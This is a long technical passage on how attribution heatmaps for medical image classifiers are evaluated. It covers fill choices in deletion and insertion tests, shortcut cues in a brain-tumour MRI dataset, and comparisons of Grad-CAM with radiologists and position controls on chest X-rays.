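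### Unfamiliar images and the choice of fill

Ordinary training images have no grey patches. When a researcher covers a region with one, the output may change because the image is now unlike the training data, regardless of what the region contained.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs. The predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and they changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. The researchers then removed the squares ranked highest by each of four explanations. One explanation was for the network itself, two were for other networks, and one was random. The predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

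Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. One is to train the network on images with missing squares. The other is to use a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and computes how much each patch should use information from the others. A researcher can leave patches out of that computation instead of filling them in.

*endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) tested five attribution methods on a colonoscopy classifier by replacing the 20% of pixels that each method scored highest with a fixed colour. On 172 polyp images with high classifier scores, the average drop in the raw score ranged from 0.518 to 1.687 across the methods. Replacing random pixels lowered the score by more, 1.906, so these drops are not good evidence that the methods found the pixels the classifier relies on. Random pixels are scattered over the whole frame,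 so replacing them probably disrupts its texture more than replacing a compact patch does. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that removing pixels at random may add misleading patterns as well as take information away.

The colonoscopy maps also show that overlap and deletion can give very different results. Across all 1,000 images, the Eigen-CAM method had the highest average overlap with the polyps, an IoU of 0.269, but deleting its top pixels raised the classifier's score by an average of 0.192.

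No fill is neutral for every network. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval patch on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the original image.

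The choice of fill can determine whether a test detects anything. Rieger and Hansen tested whether a simple gradient map beat a random ranking under IROF on 40 images. The p-value was 0.0000036 when the fill was the average colour. When the fill was black, it was 0.12, which is no evidence either way.

Generative inpainting, in which a second network paints in new content, may itself disrupt a model's predictions. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025), the average error of a system that estimates bone age from X-rays rose from 6.26 months on 200 original images to 30.11 months on inpainted versions. A researcher who saw such a change after inpainting a region could easily attribute it to the loss of the region's original content rather than to the inpainting.

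### Evidence in the outline of the mask

A fill that hides a region's contents may still show its shape. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on the masks that mark which pixels to remove from a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network predicted the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

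This leak is most serious for tests that retrain the classifier on masked images, since the retrained network can learn to classify from the masks themselves. Rong and colleagues proposed a fill that is harder to detect, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill, and 0.58 with the new fill and no retraining.

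Region replacement can also mislead, because a grey patch in the shape of a tumour still shows the tumour's size and position. The classifier may keep its answer because of the outline, and the test then understates the classifier's dependence on the tumour. Filling a margin around the lesion, as Jaheen did, makes the outline less informative.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) controls for the effect of the edit in several ways. Besides erasing the lesion, the researchers fill a region of the same shape elsewhere, and on some images they fill only a ring around an intact lesion. They also include unedited images without lesions. A system that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit would pass on the erased images but fail on the edited images that still contain the lesion.

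### Redundant evidence

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 if it detects a lesion, a marker or both, and 0.1 otherwise. On a scan with both, replacing only the lesion or only the marker leaves the score at 0.9. Each test on its own suggests that the classifier does not use the replaced region, although it uses both. Replacing both together lowers the score to 0.1.

A small drop therefore shows that the classifier doesn't need the region to classify that image, but the classifier may still use it. Occlusion correlation has the same limitation when it covers one cell at a time. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adds that a map with one score per location cannot show that a group of locations mattered only in combination.

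Redundancy also explains why sensible tests can disagree. On this scan the lesion is sufficient for the prediction, since the score stays at 0.9 when only the lesion remains, but it isn't necessary. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper argues that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparison to use, so whoever runs the test has to justify that choice by the test's purpose.

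### Classes that the network assigns to blank images

A deletion curve ends at a blank image and an insertion curve usually starts at one, so both scores depend on what the network predicts for a blank image. Suppose a network gives intact images of classes A and B a probability of 0.95 for their own class, and gives a blank image 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B. With an uninformative map, the curve might be a straight line between the two ends. The area under it is then (0.95 + 0.9)/2 = 0.925 for A and (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5 for B, for both deletion and insertion.

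Insertion makes the maps for class A look better than they are, and deletion does the same for class B. The per-class scores in Akter and colleagues' brain-tumour study fit this pattern, although the researchers did not test for it. Reporting each class's scores for the blank image and for a random ranking would reveal the effect.

### Faithfulness tests on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much these choices matter for one medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The classifier was a vision transformer that processes each scan slice by slice. It was right on 57% of the test scans, and its AUROC for malignant cases was 0.81.

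The researchers compared seven attribution methods by deletion and insertion, in steps of 5% of the image. They removed patches in four ways: with a black value and a white value, both outside the range of the real scans; with the darkest value in the scan; and by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

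| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. HiResCAM did no better than a random ranking with black patches, but did clearly better with attention masking. A score of 0.4 would be worse than random in the first column and much better than random in the last.

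The black scores are all close to one third. If a network gives the same output for every badly damaged scan, its probability for the correct class, averaged over the three classes, is exactly one third, whatever that output is. The scores are therefore consistent with a network that stops responding to the scan almost as soon as black patches appear.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, because their scores differ by less than the uncertainty in each score. The change in the distance from random is much larger. They consider attention masking the soundest option, partly because it separates the methods more clearly, but they had no independent record of what the classifier used, so they could not check this.

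They also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair, because Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, whereas maps made from attention weights alone are the same for every class. Much of the lead that one version of Grad-CAM had over a plain attention map came from being computed for the right class. When they averaged its maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the plain attention map's 0.407.

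The study covers one dataset and one type of network. It compares maps against lesions only by eye and doesn't replace the annotated lesions, so it can't show how much the classifier depended on them.

### Combining localisation with dependence

A map can do well on faithfulness and badly on localisation, or the reverse. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated pictures, one map passed the faithfulness control but matched the annotated regions worse than a random map did.

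Measuring localisation and region replacement on the same images narrows down the explanation. In the table, "high" localisation means clearly above both the chance level and the position control. "High" dependence means that replacing the annotated region causes a clearly larger drop than replacing comparable regions elsewhere.

| Localisation | Dependence | What one can conclude | What remains open |
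|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The classifier uses the annotated region, and the map shows this. | It may also use a shortcut, which could outweigh the region on other images. |
| High | Low | The map is not evidence that the prediction needs the region. | The map may misdescribe the classifier, other evidence may be enough by itself, or the fill may have left a clue. |
| Low | High | The classifier uses the region, so the low localisation score doesn't show that it ignores it. | The map may have missed the region, or it may correctly show stronger evidence elsewhere. |
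| Low | Low | The classifier can make the prediction without the region. | It may use a shortcut or real evidence outside the outline. Replacing the highlighted area, alone and together with the region, helps to check for other cues and redundancy. |

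## An accurate brain-tumour classifier whose heatmap misses the tumour

Akter and colleagues measured accuracy, localisation and faithfulness on the same brain-tumour network, so their study is useful for examining possible causes of a gap between accuracy and localisation. The gap is widest for pituitary tumours. The network classifies about 95% of these correctly, yet about 97% of the attribution mass lies outside the radiologists' outlines. The study doesn't include region replacement, so its results alone can't show whether the network depends on the tumours, but other work on the same images gives some indication.

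### The images

The slices come from a public collection often called the Cheng dataset. Two hospitals in Guangzhou and Tianjin, China, acquired them between 2005 and 2010 using a contrast agent, according to the *Systematic Review of Pituitary Gland and Pituitary Adenoma Automatic Segmentation Techniques* (2025). Of the slices, 708 show meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain, and 1,426 show gliomas, which grow within brain tissue. The other 930 show tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain.

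Every slice in the collection shows a tumour, so the network doesn't have to detect one, only classify it as one of three types. Any difference between the three groups of slices can help with that.

The 3,064 slices also come from only 233 patients, so they contain less independent information than slices from 3,064 patients would. *Two-headed UNetEfficientNets for parallel execution of segmentation and classification of brain tumors* reports 82 patients with meningioma and 89 with glioma. The remaining 62 had pituitary tumours, with an average of 15 slices each. Slices from one patient show the same skull and often the same tumour at slightly different depths, so a network trained on some of them has an advantage in classifying the rest.

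Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, estimated this advantage with four networks. Accuracy averaged over the three classes was 92–95% when each patient's slices stayed on one side of the split, and 97–98% when they could fall on both. Published scores on this dataset go even higher, such as the 99.67% that Aamir, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery*.

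Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups, or folds, keeping all of each patient's slices in the same fold. They tested the classifier on each fold after training it on the other four, with about a tenth of the training images set aside for validation. Accuracy therefore could not be inflated by training and testing on the same patients. But each test fold had only about 12 pituitary patients, so a few unusual ones could change its result a lot. The standard deviation of pituitary accuracy across the folds was 5.9 percentage points.

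The network was a ResNet-50 with an input of 384 by 384 pixels. The researchers computed Grad-CAM from its last stage, which produces a 12 by 12 grid at this input size.

### Training for consistent heatmaps

The study compares two versions of this network. The baseline learned only from the class labels. The other version had an additional training objective called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, or CGC. The idea behind CGC is that if someone flips a slice from left to right, the heatmap should flip with it. For each slice in a training batch, the method works as follows:

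1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Crop or flip the slice at random, and make the same change to the map.
3. Compute a new Grad-CAM map from the changed slice, for the same class.
4. Compare the map from step 2 with the new map of the same slice and with the new maps of the other slices in the batch. Training rewards a close match with the first and penalises a match with the others.

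If $q_i$ is the map from step 2 for slice $i$, and $m_j$ is the map from step 3 for slice $j$, the loss for slice $i$ in a batch of $n$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,m_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,m_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which for these maps runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch has three slices, and the map $q_1$ has a similarity of 0.9 to its own slice's new map and 0.5 to each of the other two. The loss is then about 0.64. If training raises the first similarity to 1 and lowers the other two to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.29. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus 0.25 times the sum of these losses over the batch.

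The formula doesn't refer to the tumour or its outline. A map that highlights an eye socket, and still highlights it when the slice is flipped, can have as low a loss as one that highlights the tumour. CGC also penalises similar maps for different slices, which may push the maps towards details specific to each image, such as the tumour.

The random crops covered as little as 8% of the slice, and Akter and colleagues warn that they may exclude relevant anatomy. A crop that leaves out the tumour keeps its label, so training on it teaches the network to name the tumour type from other tissue. Nobody has measured how much this mattered. Akter and colleagues show a few flipped examples in which the CGC maps look more alike, but they didn't measure consistency, so it is unclear how far the training achieved its direct aim.

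### Accuracy and localisation by tumour type

Each cell in this table gives the baseline first and CGC second. The meningioma figures are approximations calculated from the overall results and the number of slices in each class.

| Tumour type | Accuracy (%) | Pointing game (%) | Relevance mass accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | about 88, 90 | about 58, 76 | about 23, 37 |
| Glioma | 95.78, 97.47 | 24.98, 31.29 | 10.45, 17.08 |
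| Pituitary | 94.87, 94.26 | 7.13, 12.67 | 3.21, 5.11 |
| All slices | 93.63, 94.87 | 27.24, 36.02 | 11.17, 18.01 |

Meningioma has the lowest accuracy and by far the best localisation. Someone who used the heatmaps to decide which predictions to trust would most trust those for the class the network gets wrong most often. Tumour size could explain part of the difference in localisation, since a larger tumour overlaps more of any heatmap.

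CGC improved localisation for every tumour type. Overall, the pointing-game score rose by 8.8 points and relevance mass accuracy by 6.8 points, both more than the standard deviations across folds (1.6 to 4 points). The pointing-game gain for pituitary tumours is much less certain, at 5.5 points with a standard deviation of 7.2 points under CGC. Classification accuracy rose by 1.2 points overall but fell slightly for pituitary tumours, and the researchers don't treat either version as the better classifier.

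The study used one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed. The folds show how much the results vary with the choice of patients, but not how much they vary with the seed. Networks retrained with different seeds can have the same accuracy but use different cues, so another seed might give noticeably different heatmaps.

### Comparing 3% with chance

Neither Akter and colleagues nor the other papers discussed here that use the dataset report what share of the slice the pituitary tumours cover, but the image scale allows a rough estimate. Each slice is 512 pixels wide and each pixel is 0.49 mm wide, so the slice covers a square about 251 mm across. A round tumour 20 mm in diameter would fill 0.5% of it, and one of 40 mm would fill 2%.

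If pituitary tumours in the dataset are mostly within that range, the map's enrichment on them is between 1.6 and 6.4. A uniform map would reach 3.21% only if the typical tumour were about 51 mm across, which is very large for this gland. The pointing-game rate of 7.13% also exceeds the 0.5–2% expected from random points. So the tumours receive more of the map than they would if it were uniform, but their share is still tiny.

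The evidence on tumour size is inconsistent. *QuickTumorNet* (2020) states that the dataset's creators selected slices with large tumours. The number of slices is consistent with this. If each pituitary patient's 15 slices are spread evenly over the three viewing directions, a tumour would have to be about 3 cm long to appear in all five slices in one direction, which are 7 mm apart. However, *Evaluating the detection of small brain lesions in magnetic resonance* (Nogales, Sicilia and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,318 of the 3,064 tumour images as showing tumours under 1 cm. The paper lists the images at 256 by 256 pixels, so the researchers may have halved the diameters by applying the original pixel size to shrunken images. If their count is right, many tumours cover only about 0.1% of the slice, and the map's enrichment is higher than estimated above.

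A uniform map is also an easy baseline to beat here. The pituitary gland sits on the midline at the base of the skull in everyone, so a fixed patch there would overlap many of these tumours without any network. Akter and colleagues don't report a position control, so enrichment above 1 is weak evidence that the map responds to the individual tumour.

The coarse grid could account for some of the missing mass, because each cell is about 21 mm wide, roughly as wide as the tumour. It is less likely to explain why the peak lies outside the tumour in 93% of slices, unless many of the tumours are very small.

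### Deletion, insertion and IROF

The faithfulness scores for the baseline also differ greatly between tumour types:

| Baseline score | Meningioma | Glioma | Pituitary | All slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

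The pituitary maps lie almost entirely off the tumour, but they have the best deletion and IROF scores of the three classes. For IROF, the researchers divided each slice into 70 segments. A score of 0.91 would result if the pituitary probability dropped to zero after removing about six of them.

Akter and colleagues don't explain this pattern. The network may recognise pituitary slices by tissue outside the tumour, such as the bones and air spaces around the gland. The maps would then correctly highlight that tissue, and removing it would quickly lower the probability. Or almost any damage to the slice may move the prediction to a different class, in which case even a random ranking would get a good deletion score.

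The insertion scores partly support the second explanation. Pituitary slices have the lowest insertion and deletion scores, and meningioma slices have the highest. This would happen if the network tended to label blank or badly damaged slices as meningioma.

But damage alone can't easily explain the difference between the two pituitary scores. If the pixels were ranked at random and both tests used the same fill, the insertion and deletion scores would be equal on average, because restoring a random tenth of the pixels produces the same kind of image as deleting a random nine-tenths. Subtracting deletion from insertion therefore removes much of the effect of the blank image and gives a rough measure of how much the order of the pixels matters. The last row of the table shows this difference, which is not reported in the original study. It is 0.36 for pituitary tumours, so the order does seem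 to matter, though no more than it does for gliomas. The paper doesn't state which fill it used, and if the two tests used different ones, some of the 0.36 could come from that.

Even if the pituitary maps rank real evidence highly, that evidence could include the tumour. If the probability starts near 0.95 and falls steadily to zero, a deletion score of 0.07 means that it reaches zero once about 15% of the pixels are gone, which is more than seven times the area of a 40 mm tumour. Tumour pixels score above average on these maps, so many of them may well be in this first 15%. The curve can't show whether the probability fell because deletion removed the tumour or the tissue around it.

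CGC improved the overall insertion score from 0.73 to 0.78, but it worsened deletion from 0.36 to 0.41 and left IROF at 0.57. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the difference between them did not change. A likely explanation is that the CGC network gives the correct class a higher probability when part of the slice is missing, which raises both scores even if the maps are no better.

For pituitary tumours, relevance mass accuracy rose by more than half under CGC, from 3.21% to 5.11%, but insertion rose only from 0.43 to 0.44 and IROF from 0.91 to 0.92. The results were better for meningioma, with deletion improving from 0.69 to 0.41 and IROF from 0.44 to 0.53, although insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as evidence of better faithfulness, and their results support this.

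### What the rest of the slice reveals

Earlier work had already given good reason to suspect that the network could classify the images without using the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022) showed in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* that the Cheng dataset allows accurate classification of tumour type "with no information regarding the tumour itself". They attribute this to how radiologists selected the slices.

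An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and somebody had to choose which ones to include. A radiologist who wants to show a pituitary tumour picks slices that pass through the pituitary gland. In a horizontal view, those slices lie low in the head and show different structures from slices near the top of the brain. A network that recognises the level of the slice can therefore guess "pituitary" without examining the tumour. It would not have this clue if it received the whole scan, because the clue comes from the radiologist choosing slices where the tumour is.

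The errors in Li and Oluwadare's study are consistent with this. With patients kept separate, their ResNet-50 labelled 42 of 708 meningioma slices as pituitary tumours, but only 5 of 1,426 glioma slices. The other three networks showed the same imbalance. Meningiomas can grow close to the pituitary gland, whereas gliomas usually grow elsewhere, so a network that relies on location would confuse meningiomas with pituitary tumours more often than it would gliomas. Meningiomas may also look more like pituitary tumours than gliomas do.

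Slice selection may not be the only bias. Li and Oluwadare note that patient identifiers starting with "MR" occur only among the gliomas. The networks don't see identifiers, but if these patients came through a different scanner or hospital system, their images could differ in ways unrelated to the tumour. The dataset doesn't record which hospital each image came from, so nobody can check this from the public files.

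Wallis and Buvat showed that the information is available outside the tumour, but not that a network trained on whole slices, such as Akter and colleagues' ResNet-50, uses it. The network could have learned from the tumour, its surroundings or both, and Akter and colleagues say their results don't settle whether non-tumour features contributed.

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, a study of related collections, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to tell images with a tumour from images without one, using only file size, pixel dimensions and compression settings. It scored 0.959, close to the 0.967 of a ResNet-50 that received the images. The ResNet-50 never received the file data, but it may have used traces that the same differences in acquisition left in the pixels.

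*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tests networks on a four-class collection that includes images from the Cheng dataset. The researchers could use the networks' features to predict which of two source collections a tumour image came from with 82–86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger collection. The mix of classes differs between the sources, so the networks may separate the classes partly by source rather than by tumour. When the researchers removed the brain from the test images, classification accuracy fell to 26–40%, where chance is 25%. The networks therefore seem to have relied mainly on the brain region, although removing it may also have disrupted their predictions. That region includes healthy tissue as well as the tumour, so the result doesn't show that they relied on the tumour.

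Li and Oluwadare came closest to testing whether classifiers use the tumour in the Cheng dataset. They took 44 networks trained on whole slices and tested them on slices with parts masked out. Accuracy averaged over the classes was between 80% and 93% with only the non-tumour tissue visible, and between 36% and 48% with only the tumour visible, where chance is 33%.

The low scores for the tumour alone are hard to interpret, because a small bright patch on an empty background looks nothing like the training images. A network could fail on it even if it relied on tumours in ordinary slices. The high scores without the tumour are more informative, because most of the slice is intact. They show that these networks can usually identify the tumour type when the tumour's interior is hidden. The correctly classified slices must include many pituitary ones. If a network averages 93% over three classes,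 it must get at least 79% of the pituitary slices right, because it can't exceed 100% on the other two classes. At an average of 80%, the minimum is only 40%.

The hole left by the mask may also help the networks, since its position alone could indicate a pituitary tumour. Li and Oluwadare also made images with the hole moved elsewhere, which could help measure this effect, but don't report the scores. Some of the 44 networks had also trained on other slices from the test patients, which may have raised the upper end of the range.

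Even so, the masking results make it likely that the surroundings also contribute to the pituitary predictions in Akter and colleagues' study. Their network had the same basic architecture as one of the four that Li and Oluwadare tested, and it was trained on the same images. If it does use the surroundings, a heatmap that lies mostly outside the outline could accurately reflect how the network classifies. The tumour may still matter if it and its surroundings provide redundant evidence.

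## Accuracy and localisation on chest X-rays

Akter and colleagues' brain-tumour results come from one architecture and three classes. Chest X-rays allow a wider comparison because radiologists have outlined many findings on them. In one collection, two separate groups of radiologists outlined the same images. Scoring one group against the other gives a specialist's score on the same metrics, which is a fairer standard for a map than a perfect score.

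### The CheXlocalize benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that later studies build on. It uses 668 test X-rays from 500 CheXpert patients. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on these images, and their outlines, called CheXlocalize, serve as the annotated regions. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings following the same instructions. They also marked the most representative point of each finding, so that the researchers could score radiologists as well as saliency maps in the pointing game.

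The researchers compared seven attribution methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three convolutional architectures, and Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on one of them, DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally localised best, so they compared this combination with radiologists. They averaged its predictions and maps over ten saved versions of the network, chosen separately for each finding. A single version had a lower mean IoU on all ten findings, so the published scores are probably better than a single network would get.

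The gap between accuracy and localisation is clearest for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes. The classifier's AUROC was 0.969, one of the highest of the ten, but its mean IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.357, compared with 0.933 for the radiologists. The localisation scores cover only X-rays on which the classifier had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses can't explain the gap.

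The shape of support devices partly explains their low IoU. A catheter is long and thin, so even a broad patch of heat centred on it has a low IoU. The outlines may also leave out some of the evidence the classifier uses. Saporta and colleagues told the radiologists to ignore the wires and stickers of heart monitors, which many patients with tubes also have. A classifier could use these to predict "support devices", and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

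Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists overall, but Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the classifier or the map caused the gap.

However, Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung). Its IoU for consolidation was 56% higher, probably more because the radiologists disagreed than because the map was good. The point the radiologists chose for consolidation fell inside the reference outline only 51% of the time, so the two groups often disagreed about where it was. Grad-CAM's hit rate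 was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

### Size, shape and confidence

The researchers also examined which findings the maps localise poorly. Grad-CAM's IoU rose with the size of the outline (coefficient 0.566). It was lower for more elongated outlines (−0.425) and for those that left more of their tightest enclosing rectangle empty (−0.256). Elongation was measured as the rectangle's long side divided by its short side. The hit rate followed the same pattern.

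The paper describes the scaling of these variables in two ways. If each runs from 0 to 1, which fits the coefficients better, the expected IoU is about 0.57 higher for the largest outline than for the smallest. Some of that difference arises because larger regions overlap more by chance. But large regions also raise the radiologists' scores, and the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was still widest for small findings with complex shapes.

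For every finding, IoU also tended to be higher when the classifier gave a higher probability. The rank correlation between the two was 0.285 over all findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), where 1 means that both put the images in the same order and 0 means that there is no tendency either way. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the classifier is confident that a finding is present.

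The scoring may have produced part of this correlation. The confidence analysis includes X-rays on which the classifier missed the finding. For the full-dataset results, the researchers blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off, which gives an IoU of zero. If they used the same maps in the confidence analysis, low confidence automatically led to a low IoU. In any case, a correlation of 0.285 is too weak for a doctor to infer much about an individual heatmap from the classifier's confidence.

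### Position controls on two collections

A map can also score well by highlighting the place where a finding usually appears. Qiu (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* with position controls, which move each predicted box without resizing it. The main test used 984 boxes that radiologists drew around eight types of finding on 880 ChestX-ray14 images. Qiu trained three architectures three times each, using only image-level labels.

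Qiu tested two standard maps, Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the final feature maps using the weights of the network's last layer. Qiu drew a box around the largest connected area above half of each map's range and compared it with three controls of the same size: one shifted, one at a random position and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the map had to beat the best control.

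A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, which is a lenient standard. On DenseNet-121, averaged over the eight findings, CAM was correct for 48% of boxes and Grad-CAM for 53%. Their strongest controls, which don't use the map's position, were correct for 37% and 36%, or about three-quarters of CAM's score and two-thirds of Grad-CAM's. At the more usual standard of 0.5, only 14% of all CAM boxes and 12% of all Grad-CAM boxes were correct.

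Including cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, can make the average misleading. Qiu also used a looser measure, which requires only a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the annotated one. On this measure, a fixed box the same size as CAM's succeeded on every cardiomegaly image, because the heart is always in nearly the same place. Leaving out cardiomegaly lowered CAM's average from 49% to 42%.

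That left seven findings that could be used to test whether a map locates anything. Across the three architectures and both measures, the standard maps beat their controls on only two to four of the seven. Qiu counted a finding only if the difference was statistically significant in all three training runs.

Choosing the strongest control after seeing the results makes the test stricter, and Qiu's simulations suggest that the counts are minimums. But the test is lenient in omitting what is usually the hardest control to beat, a box placed at the average position of the same finding in other patients.

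A low-scoring map can still contain information about position. Grad-CAM was correct for only 13% of nodules, which are small round spots in the lung. But in each training run, Grad-CAM and its control gave different results on 7 to 10 images, and Grad-CAM was correct on all of them. Comparing only average scores would put the cardiomegaly map far above the nodule map.

The results also depend on how the researcher draws the box. The typical CAM box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, and the typical Grad-CAM box 2.8 times. These networks average each final feature map and then apply a single linear layer, so Grad-CAM at that layer is the CAM map with its negative values set to zero, up to a constant factor. CAM keeps the negative values, so the threshold halfway through its range is lower and its box is larger. If Qiu computed both maps at this layer, this alone could account for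 much of the difference between them. Raising CAM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 of its range shrank the typical box to 2.1 times the annotated size and raised accuracy over all 984 boxes from 53% to 59%, compared with Grad-CAM's 57% at the original threshold.

### How radiologists do against the same controls

If nobody could beat the position controls, failing to beat them would say little about the maps. Qiu therefore tested people on CheXlocalize, treating the three benchmark radiologists' outlines as predictions and the other two radiologists' outlines as the annotated regions. These are the numbers of findings on which each source of boxes beat its own controls, at an IoU of at least 0.1:

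| Source of the predicted box | ChestX-ray14 | CheXlocalize |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 of 7 | 3 of 10 |
| Three benchmark radiologists | not tested | 7 of 8 |
| Two reference radiologists (roles reversed) | not tested | 4 of 8 |

The ChestX-ray14 column is for DenseNet-121. The totals differ because Qiu dropped any finding for which a control already reached the maximum. On the looser measure, CAM and Grad-CAM each beat their controls on two of eight CheXlocalize findings, and the radiologists beat theirs on four of eight in either role. The controls can therefore be beaten, but the radiologists had an advantage because Qiu scored them only on findings that both groups had marked, which removes some of the hardest cases.

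The result drops from seven findings to four when the groups swap roles because they drew outlines of different sizes. On the 1,294 findings that both groups marked, the benchmark radiologists' outline had a median area of 68% of the reference outline and was larger only 15% of the time. The control is a moved copy of the predicted outline. It is weak when the prediction is the smaller outline, because the copy often misses the target, and harder to beat when the prediction is the larger one, because the copy still overlaps the target much of the time.

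This difference also affects the benchmark scores in Saporta and colleagues' study. For at least half of the shared findings, it limited the radiologists' IoU to 0.68 or less, no matter how well they agreed on position. Their highest mean IoU was 0.720, for cardiomegaly. Grad-CAM tends to mark larger areas than radiologists do, so generous reference outlines may have helped it score higher than the radiologists on consolidation and atelectasis.

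### A map that localises better but describes the classifier worse

Qiu also built a new map, PACE, short for "population anomaly and class evidence". It multiplies the CAM map by a second map that shows where an X-ray looks unusual. A separate network, trained on X-rays without any disease labels, converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The anomaly score of the patch at position $i$ is its distance from the most similar patch at the same position in 1,000 other X-rays:

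$$A(i)=\min_{r}\lVert f_i(x)-f_i(r)\rVert.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the list of numbers for the patch at position $i$ in X-ray $x$, and $r$ runs over the 1,000 reference X-rays. PACE rescales both maps to between 0 and 1, then multiplies them at each location.

On DenseNet-121, PACE was correct for 60% of boxes, averaged over the eight findings, compared with 53% for Grad-CAM and 48% for CAM. It beat its controls on six of the seven remaining findings. Part of its lead over Grad-CAM and CAM came from drawing smaller boxes. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds to give all three maps boxes of similar size, PACE's accuracy across all boxes was 5.0 percentage points higher than CAM's and 5.8 points higher than Grad-CAM's.

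PACE did worse when Qiu checked the maps against the classifier, using occlusion correlation computed from ranks on a 16 by 16 grid. On DenseNet-121, the average correlations were 0.223 for CAM, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.154 for PACE. PACE also came last on the other two architectures and on CheXlocalize.

PACE multiplies CAM scores by anomaly scores, which explains both results. Suppose a classifier relies mainly on something at the edge of the image and less on a lesion, and CAM correctly scores them 0.9 and 0.6. If the edge looks ordinary and the lesion unusual, their anomaly scores might be 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.54, so the peak moves to the lesion. The new map localises the lesion better but no longer shows what matters most to the classifier. The anomaly map would be the same for any classifier, including one that ignored the lungs.

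The anomaly map alone was correct for 50% of boxes, about the same as CAM. It doesn't depend on the classifier or on which finding the researcher is looking for, so a map can score about as high as CAM on localisation without containing any information about the classifier.

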